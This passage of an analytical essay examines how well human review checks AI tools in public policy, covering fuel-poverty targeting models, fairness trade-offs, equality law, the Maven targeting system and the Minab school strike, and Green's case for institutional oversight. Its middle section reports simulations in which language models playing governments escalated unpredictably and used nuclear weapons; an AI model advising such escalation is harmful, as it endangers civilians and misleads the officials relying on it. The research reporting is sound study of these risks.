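*Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a paper on Indonesia, defines two error rates. The exclusion error is the share of poor households that a programme misses, and the inclusion error is the share of recipients who are not poor. For fuel poverty, dropping the threshold cut the exclusion error from 70% to 55% but raised the inclusion error from 65% to 75%. The model was responsible for only part of these errors. About a million fuel-poor households in England claim no means-tested benefit, and DESNZ estimates that around 30% of households on a qualifying benefit miss out for reasons such as the bill being in someone else's name.

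The expansion costs about £400 million a year and reaches about 500,000 more fuel-poor households, or roughly £800 for each. Much of the remaining money still helps other people on low incomes. But every household pays the levy, so a poor household that still misses out is about £15 a year worse off.

DESNZ also tried another measure of need, which counts low-income households that would have to spend more than 10% of their income after housing costs on energy. About 55% of recipients met this definition with or without the threshold. So the model focused the money on people in need under one definition but made little difference under the other. A reviewer cannot choose between the definitions by checking the regression.

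*Energy poverty prediction and effective targeting for just transitions with machine learning* points out that households vulnerable to energy costs are not necessarily poor, so a scheme that starts from benefit records will miss some of them, however good its model is. According to *Continuing the Warm Home Discount Scheme*, the government has nonetheless decided to keep the discount's current eligibility rules when it extends the scheme to winter 2030/31.

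### Who is missing from the data

One possible remedy is more data. The Committee on Fuel Poverty, which advises the government, urged it to adopt machine learning for targeting "as a matter of urgency" and suggested adding smart-meter data later. The company UrbanTide has developed uZero, a tool that combines anonymised smart-meter data from across Great Britain with other datasets to find areas at risk of fuel poverty.

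A household without a smart meter contributes no readings to an AI tool that uses smart-meter data. Digitally excluded households, which lack internet access or the skills to use it, are also missing from online surveys and from data that energy companies collect through apps. If they struggle to claim benefits online, they are missing from benefit records too.

Suppose a town has 8,000 homes with smart meters, of which 800 need help, and 2,000 homes without, of which 600 need help. If a tool finds 600 of the homes in need, all of them with meters, it finds 43% of the 1,400 that need help. Its developers would calculate 75% (600 of 800), because they can test it only on homes that supply data.

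Even households with meters can look less needy than they are. *Energy Justice and Equity* (2023) describes the energy equity gap, which compares the outdoor temperatures at which low-income and high-income households turn on their cooling. A household that waits until it is hotter uses less electricity, so a model that treats high consumption as a sign of need may rank it as less needy than a richer neighbour.

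Errors can also run in opposite directions for different disadvantaged groups. *Under the Radar* (2021) used machine learning to map poverty and access to electricity in Indian villages from satellite images of night-time lights. It compared villages of scheduled tribes and scheduled castes, two officially recognised disadvantaged groups, with otherwise similar villages. The maps overestimated poverty and underestimated electrification in scheduled-tribe villages, and did the reverse in scheduled-caste villages. A government that used the maps to decide where to extend the grid would therefore tend to pass over scheduled-caste villages that needed it. An audit that combined the two groups could miss this because the errors would partly cancel out.

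Conflict forecasts can have a similar gap. Many early-warning models are trained on databases of violent events that researchers compile largely from news reports. Suppose two districts each suffer ten attacks a month, but journalists report nine in the district near the capital and three in the remote one. In the training data, the remote district has a third as many attacks. If fighting then closes the road and cuts the phone lines there, reports may stop just as attacks increase. The model could forecast calm, and the forecast would seem correct because the next month's news would also miss the attacks.

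To detect this kind of error, a ministry needs evidence from a different source than the model's data. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) demonstrates such a test. It simulates aid programmes for the poorest 20% of a country's regions, then compares how many rural and urban regions qualify under satellite-based predictions and under direct measures of poverty. A foreign ministry could try something similar for a sample of districts, using hospital records or interviews with refugees, although these also have gaps.

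### When fairness measures conflict

A tool can treat two areas equally by some measures and very unequally by another, even with perfect data on both. Suppose each area has 1,000 households and the ministry's tool flags those that seem to need help with their bills.

| | Area where 40% are in need | Area where 10% are in need |
|---|---|---|
| Households in need | 400 | 100 |
| In need and flagged | 240 | 60 |
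| Not in need but flagged | 60 | 15 |
| Share of flagged households in need | 80% | 80% |
| Share of needy households found | 60% | 60% |
| Share of other households wrongly flagged | 10% | 1.7% |

A flag is equally reliable in both areas, and a needy household has the same chance of getting one. But a household that doesn't need help is six times as likely to get a flag in the poorer area. This follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of households in need, *v* the share of flagged households that are in need and *t* the share of needy households found, then

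$$\text{false-flag rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t$$

When *v* and *t* are the same in both areas but *p* differs, the false-flag rates must differ too, unless the tool makes no false flags or finds nobody.

The ministry could equalise the false-flag rates only by giving up something else. If it raised the rate in the richer area to 10% and still found 60% of the households in need there, only 40% of the flags would be right. If it instead lowered the rate in the poorer area to 1.7% and kept 80% of the flags right, it would find only 40 of the 400 households in need.

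The measure to prioritise depends on what a flag leads to. A household that wrongly gets a rebate is £150 better off, while a needy household that the tool misses may go cold, so the share of needy households that the tool finds probably matters most. If a flag led to a fraud investigation, the false-flag rate would matter much more. A fixed budget complicates the choice, because each wrongly flagged household takes a rebate that a needy one could have had.

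### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one applicant from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The reviewers' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

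About a third of the reviewers decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used applicants' gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use either characteristic. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

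Reviewers followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Reviewers who decided without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, reviewers favoured men, so the warning and the explanation did not prevent discrimination.

Automation bias does not explain this well, because reviewers often ignored the AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

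Reviewers who see one choice at a time can find a plausible reason for each, but discrimination shows up only when someone adds up the results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. An official who approves regional energy plans one by one could similarly miss a pattern of discrimination across them.

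### Equality duties

British equality law applies to general policies as well as decisions about individuals. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must give proper thought ("due regard") to ending discrimination, making opportunities more equal and improving relations between groups. The duty covers nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. Income is not one of them, so the £4 levy would raise an issue under the duty only through its effects on groups such as disabled people.

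Public bodies must consider these effects but may still go ahead. However, they cannot assume that their software is fair. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex.

DESNZ applied the duty when it expanded the Warm Home Discount and compared recipients with the fuel-poor population by disability, illness, age and ethnicity. It did not analyse sex, religion or sexual orientation because its household survey either did not record them or could not support the analysis. The Equality Act separately prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Ofgem warns energy companies that unintentional bias in AI can lead to both direct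 and indirect discrimination.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on many grounds and binds member states when they implement EU law. More detailed EU legislation covers racial discrimination in goods, services and social protection, but its rules on age and disability mainly concern employment. A disabled person who missed out on energy support would therefore often have to rely on national law. The AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment will cover high-risk tools used to decide who gets essential benefits, but probably not a ministry's demand forecast.

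US federal law still prohibits intentional discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, but the government has retreated from enforcement against "disparate impact", where a neutral policy has unequal effects. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its main rules for funded programmes. The separate safeguards for high-impact AI still apply. *Energy Justice and Equity* cites research in which Black and Hispanic households were more likely to struggle to meet their energy needs. Federal enforcement now seems unlikely if a support model with neutral inputs misses these households more often.

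### A say for the people affected

Review by an official does not give the people affected a say. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Ji instead asks whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

While the Warm Home Discount's threshold applied, a household could challenge a low score by calling a helpline and having it recalculated, for example from its home's energy certificate. But according to DESNZ's *Evaluation of the Warm Home Discount scheme 2022-23 to 2023-24* (2026), households with low scores received no letter, so they had to suspect a mistake themselves. The evaluation's survey and interviews with the public covered only people who had received the rebate, which left out households that the model wrongly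 turned away. The evaluation concluded that the 2022 reforms had been effective at meeting their aims, one of which was better targeting, although it had not directly assessed targeting.

People affected by AI decisions can also take part before a government chooses its tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that US agencies recruit and train them, and involve them in buying systems and setting standards. The proposal is modelled on a Food and Drug Administration programme that gives patients a role in overseeing drug development. It notes that different fairness measures cannot all be satisfied at once, and that affected people should help choose between them. It also warns against consulting people without giving them any influence.

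A representative of low-income households probably couldn't check the ministry's 60 GW forecast, but they could ask who would pay for the standby station and whose power would go off first, ideally before the minister signed the contract. People in a remote district that a foreign government's conflict model overlooks are in a much weaker position, because they cannot vote in that country and probably do not know the model exists.

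## Review in security policy under secrecy and time pressure

Advice about threats, targets or escalation often rests on classified evidence. A consumer group cannot ask for a list of suspected missile sites the way it can ask an energy ministry for its list of planned data centres. The advice also often concerns an opponent who may be trying to mislead whoever prepares it, and officials sometimes have only minutes to act on it.

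The evidence on human review under secrecy and time pressure comes from official rules, an experiment with members of the public, simulations in which language models play governments, and press reports that rely heavily on anonymous officials. None of it comes from directly observing policy advisers as they check an AI tool's output.

### Classified evidence and opponents who deceive

Intelligence agencies protect their sources by limiting who knows their identities, so a reviewer may see what a source claimed but not why anyone believed it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American assessments that the country had mobile biological-weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. In 2005, a presidential commission criticised the agencies for failing to check his reliability. German intelligence had passed on dozens of reports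 from him, so software that merely counted reports would have rated the claim as well supported.

Unlike the weather in an energy forecast, an opponent can also learn what a model looks for and change its behavior. Suppose a foreign ministry's model searches satellite images for military trucks near a border. In past data, trucks appeared before 80% of attacks but in only 10% of ordinary months. If the chance of an attack next month is 5% before anyone looks at the images, a sighting raises it to 30% and no sighting lowers it to about 1%. Now suppose the opponent hides its trucks, so that they appear before only 10% of attacks. The images then provide no information, and the chance of an attack without a sighting is still 5%, but the model continues to give 1%. Back-testing would not reveal the error, because earlier attackers didn't hide their trucks.

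### American rules on force and on advice

Human judgement over the use of force is different from reviewing advice. A commander can think carefully about whether to attack a naval base while using a map that wrongly shows a clinic as part of the base.

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each strike. It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this review, including those that protect bases and ships against attacks too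 fast or too numerous for people to handle.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Software that recommends targets to a person does not fit that definition. Keeping a person between the software and the weapon therefore makes the directive less relevant to the quality of the software's advice.

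A White House framework on AI in national security, issued with a presidential memorandum in October 2024, came closer to covering advice. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel. It also barred them from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a clear warning to the reader, and from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The framework required further safeguards for high-impact uses, including risk assessments and training.

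The framework can't be treated as settled policy in 2026. President Biden issued the memorandum under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Trump then ordered a review of everything agencies had done under that order. The commitment on nuclear weapons has firmer support, since Congress adopted a similar policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025. The civilian rules on high-impact AI can't replace the framework, because they exclude national security systems.

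Intelligence analysts also follow older standards that apply whatever software they use. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, requires them to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain why a judgement has changed. It also requires analysis to be independent of political considerations and provides an ombuds for complaints about bias. These standards are well suited to reviewing an AI-drafted briefing, and they cover information and independence better than most AI rules do.

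The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, with "unlikely" meaning 20–45% and "likely" meaning 55–80%. A model that gives a 30% chance of war next month would therefore be correct to write in its briefing that war is unlikely, but a minister who would never accept a 30% chance of a blackout might well stop reading there.

### Who trusts the machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use AI advice in a national-security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer and could change it after some of them received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. The researchers measured reliance by whether participants switched to match the advice.

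People in the study with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task also mattered. If officials behave in the same way, a half-day introduction to AI could make some of them worse reviewers by replacing their suspicion with misplaced confidence. But the study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge rather than training anyone, and its participants were not risking their careers, working with colleagues or handling classified evidence.

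Researchers have also examined the advice itself by having language models act in imaginary crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which began peacefully. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

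Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but far more aggressive in games with one. This is worrying for crisis advice because officials are most likely to want a quick answer when a deadline is close.

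A high rate of nuclear use in a game is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. Models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and on how the researchers set up the discussion. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results, so a ministry would have good reason to doubt a model's simulation of either a cautious or a reckless foreign leader.

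None of these simulations included a reviewer, and a model that plays a president does a different job from one that drafts options for a person. The simulations do show that a dangerous choice can be rare enough for a single run to miss it. If a model recommends an attack in 20% of runs, an official who runs it once has an 80% chance of missing that recommendation. With ten runs, the official has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once.

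### Maven in the Iran war

The US military used AI on a large scale to help select targets in the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff draw up targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Those totals do not show how many of the targets Maven had recommended, or how many of them planners had chosen long before the war.

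The actual review time is not known, but if each of 1,000 targets had taken one person 20 minutes to review, the work would have required about 333 hours, or 42 people working one eight-hour shift each. A large military command could probably find 42 people, so the number of targets alone does not prove that review was a formality.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window for review, which made meaningful human control over targets increasingly difficult. He gave no figure for the length of that window. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander in charge, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

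### The Minab school strike

On that first day, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Another UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died.

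The Intercept (2026) reported that President Trump blamed Iran and that the US military declined to endorse his claim. By 11 March, officials were telling reporters that a preliminary inquiry pointed to the US. The Washington Post (2026) said the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The school shared a block with buildings used by the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which Just Security, a legal journal, considers a lawful target.

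Several explanations have since appeared in the press, all of which begin with old data. Sources told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it among the recommended sites. According to EconoTimes' summary of that investigation, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took minutes.

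The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that CNN's sources instead blamed officials for ignoring repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The sources said the officials did this for the sake of "expediency", although the software used to develop targets contained alerts. A third account concerns staffing. Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* cites an NPR report that cuts had left Central Command with one person working on civilian casualties when the war began. Bloomberg also reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site.

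These accounts could all be true, but each implies a different failure of review. If staff trusted Maven too much, nobody noticed the error. If officials ignored the alerts, somebody or something had raised the problem and those with authority did nothing. If the specialists had gone, the people best able to spot the school never saw the file. Better explanations of Maven's recommendations might have helped a little in the first case, but not in the other two.

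It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the error. A planner with a paper list would have found the same wrong label, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). But software that turns a database into a list of targets within minutes removes many of the chances somebody might have had to look at the building. As with the data centres that the energy ministry counted twice, checking the recommendation against the same records would only have confirmed it, so the reviewer needed a recent photograph. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept that the first images and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start".

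Pentagon data from a 2024 report, quoted by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These older figures do not settle the question either, because the software has probably changed a good deal since, and because a system that recognised every building perfectly could still have had the wrong record of what this one was for.

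David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is quite likely, and Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. But a person made the final decision in all the competing accounts, so his remark is not evidence of how well anyone had checked the target.

The Pentagon has the evidence that could decide between them. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.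 Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a publication date, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders can't tell who reviewed the school as a target, for how long, or which alerts they saw.

Even suppliers may not know what part their systems played in a strike. Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, according to The New York Times (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. Without that knowledge, a company cannot learn from the mistake or correct its product.

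### Slower security advice

Conflict early warning is much closer to energy forecasting. VIEWS, a research project based in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Outsiders can compare these forecasts with what happened. A foreign ministry that receives a worrying forecast also has time to check the inputs, consult its embassy and run a second model. Its first response may be to send an envoy, which is cheap and easy to reverse.

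Review is still difficult here. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, point out that new outbreaks in previously peaceful countries are much harder to forecast than violence in countries with recent conflict. A model can score well by predicting that current wars will continue, which the ministry already expects.

Suppose a ministry follows 150 peaceful countries, and its model puts 20 of them on a watch list. During the year, war breaks out in two of the listed countries and one of the others. Although 90% of the warnings were false alarms, the list was useful because the listed countries were 13 times as likely to have a war as the rest (2 in 20 against 1 in 130). A reviewer who judged the list by its false alarms would start ignoring it. A warning would also count as a false alarm if an envoy had prevented the war.

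An early-warning reviewer gets more feedback than someone who checks one winter forecast a year, though the feedback is harder to interpret. The opponent can still deceive the reviewer, but the reviewer has weeks to look for a second source that the opponent does not control.

### Whether speed and secrecy justify lighter review

Officials who want less review can reasonably argue that delay can lead to deaths, because an adversary may use the time to move, attack first or hide a target. Each additional reader of a secret plan could also leak it. People working without AI make terrible mistakes too. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, which investigators blamed on human error. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than a hurried officer, asking that officer to recheck its output may delay the decision without making it safer.

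Time pressure is a convincing reason to limit human review in missile defence, where the missile would land before a committee could decide. Even there, acting quickly can cause fatal mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, whose crews had very little time to question the system, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. The rules on autonomous weapons already treat such defences as a special case, and officials need a separate reason to extend the exception to stationary targets.

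The school in Minab was such a target. Whatever determined the hour of the attack, the school's location was fixed and Washington chose when to start the war, so staff could have rechecked the site in the preceding weeks. A government that creates its own time pressure has a weak excuse for skipping a check, particularly if the software has just saved it hours of work.

The laws of war also require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, but if Maven cuts list-making from hours to minutes, it surely makes more verification feasible.

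The burden of checking may also be smaller than it sounds. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and a 20-minute review of each target catches half of the errors. Reviewers would then spend 333 hours to prevent five mistaken strikes, or about 67 hours per strike prevented. If they have only the original database and catch no errors, those hours are wasted, so the information available to reviewers matters more than the number of minutes they get.

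Secrecy justifies limiting who reviews advice, but not reviewing it less. A leaked target list could get pilots killed, so outsiders cannot inspect it beforehand. That leaves fewer people who might catch an error later, so the insiders' check has to be more thorough. The need for secrecy before an attack also does not explain silence nine months afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a person or a machine decides. That seems too strong for a strike that nobody can undo, but he is right that a military that never checks cannot know whether its tools are helping.

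### What the US and China said in November 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later in the interview said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three quotations are from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

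The first of these promises could cover every target on a list, but the last would be met if a president ordered a war, even if nobody looked at the targets. The operation that destroyed the Minab school would have met that last promise, because Trump gave the order to attack Iran.

China's official account is vaguer and does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump rejected global regulation of AI that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

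*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. There is no public definition of a major operation or of what the person involved must do, and no way to check compliance.

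The United States and China have reached some limited agreements on AI and crisis communication. After Biden and Xi met in November 2024, the White House published their statement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, including a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI warning system mistook the other side's exercise for an attack, a working telephone line would let reviewers get information from outside the system, though they would have to decide whether to trust it.

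## Ways to keep review effective, and the case for relying on it less

Few researchers think human review works well as governments now practise it, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want to help individual reviewers do better. Others agree with *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) that institutions should decide whether a tool is fit to use at all and expect much less of the people who check its output. The most radical suggestion is to let well-tested software run without human review wherever people add little.

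The evidence comes from laboratory tasks, courts, police forces, companies' sales forecasts and forecasting contests. Almost none of it concerns policy advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An analyst who has already seen a model's forecast of 60 GW may find it hard to form an independent view. One remedy is to have the analyst write down an estimate before seeing the model's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested different ways of presenting AI suggestions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others either had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

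As a group, these three obstacles led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than explanations alone did, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from judging first. People also rated the most helpful designs worst, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. Policy analysts may well enjoy hard thinking, but if a ministry's software irritates them, they will probably look for ways around it.

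A written first estimate also lets the ministry measure how much the advice moved the analyst:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's forecast} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the analyst first writes 56 GW, sees the model's 60 GW and settles on 59 GW, the weight is 0.75. A weight of 1 every time means the analyst always adopts the model's figure. That may be sensible if the model is better, but then the ministry shouldn't count the analyst's agreement as a second opinion.

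Asking an analyst to write their own estimate only works if nobody tells them the model's figure first. This is difficult when the figure is the reason for the meeting, so the analyst would have to write the estimate before the modellers run the forecast.

### Giving reasons for agreement

Some organisations require written reasons and a supervisor's approval when a reviewer overrides a tool but nothing when the reviewer agrees, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Green mentions this practice in child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as something researchers should evaluate.

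A reviewer who cares only about blame, and faces 4 units of it for either kind of mistake, overrides a forecast when a flaw is more likely than not. If an override also requires paperwork that feels as bad as 2 units of blame, the threshold rises to 75%:

$$p > \frac{4 + 2}{4 + 4} = 0.75$$

If agreement requires the same paperwork, the two burdens cancel and the threshold returns to 50%.

The evidence for requiring reviewers to give written reasons for agreement is indirect. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Nobody seems to have tested whether written reasons have the same effect on officials. Reviewers could easily write "consistent with previous winters" every time, or have a language model write something longer.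 A better form would require reviewers to give the strongest evidence against the forecast and name one input they checked at its source.

### Second models and challenge teams

A second model helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 2 GW. If their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1.4 GW. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is possible when both models use the same list of data centres, the figure is 1.9 GW and the second model adds very little. A ministry would therefore gain more from a crude model with separately collected data than from a sophisticated one that uses the same data as the first.

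A challenge team's job is to argue against the advice. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that groups thought better when one member really disagreed than when one was told to play devil's advocate. So a ministry should look for people who have real doubts about the standby station, perhaps in the team that would rather spend the money on insulation.

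Real dissenters can also be wrong. In 1976, the CIA let an outside panel of hawkish experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. The panel predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. A challenge team should record its own predictions so that the ministry can check their accuracy too.

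### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Even if these methods help, they may not help enough to justify what governments promise. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 put limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, 14 stressed that a person must keep discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be meaningful.

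Green argues that none of these approaches has much evidence behind it. The restrictions on solely automated decisions apply to few cases, since officials already make the final decision in most of the controversial ones, and an organisation can escape them by adding a nominal reviewer. People with discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode risk-assessment software, often to detain people it recommended releasing. The policies that require meaningful oversight call for reviewers to understand the tool and weigh all the relevant information, but experiments suggest people rarely manage this.

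Poor training is only part of the difficulty. Green cites Bainbridge's point that organisations ask people to check machines that outperform them. Green accepts that research might help, and mentions having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the advice as a promising method, but doubts that training or design could fully solve the problem.

The promise of review then itself does harm, because it reassures the public about tools that may not deserve trust. If something goes wrong, agency leaders and suppliers can blame the reviewer. In Detroit, after a false facial-recognition match led to the arrest of an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Better detective work might have prevented the arrest, but the chief had chosen to use the software.

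Green discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score must not change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge. The same reasoning applies to a ministry that defends its forecast as "only one input". If the forecast can't change the decision, the ministry doesn't need to pay for it, and if it can, its quality matters a great deal.

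### What Green would do instead

Green proposes institutional oversight, meaning control by an organisation or the public over whether and how to use a tool. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to publish a written justification. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the software became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

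| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **Trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people |

In the two boxes that say "mainly or only people", the tool could play a part if rigorous research showed that it improved people's decisions. The agency would test this in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool, and would keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification before the agency could start using the tool. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

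The standby decision has two parts under this scheme. Forecasting the winter peak needs little discretion, so a trustworthy model could do most of it. Deciding whether to spend public money in response to the forecast means weighing the risk of a blackout against other uses of the money, so people should make that decision. A promise that "a human reviews the output" doesn't distinguish between these two tasks.

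### Objections to institutional oversight

Much of the evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly concerns decisions about individuals, in which staff often had little time and no independent information. It does not show that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline, where staff could check the tool against callers' accounts. The conditions of review evidently affect how well it works, and an institution can change them.

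Approval in advance also cannot catch errors that arise later. A legislature might approve the ministry's forecasting model in 2026 after excellent tests, and in 2027 a modeller might enter the same data centres twice, so someone still has to check each year's inputs.

Agencies would write their own justifications, and the official who wants the tool may well choose the experiments. American agencies already classify their own AI systems and sometimes waive the rules for them. A small ministry with four analysts can't run an informative experiment on them, so it would probably have to use evidence from other ministries or rely on rehearsals with planted errors.

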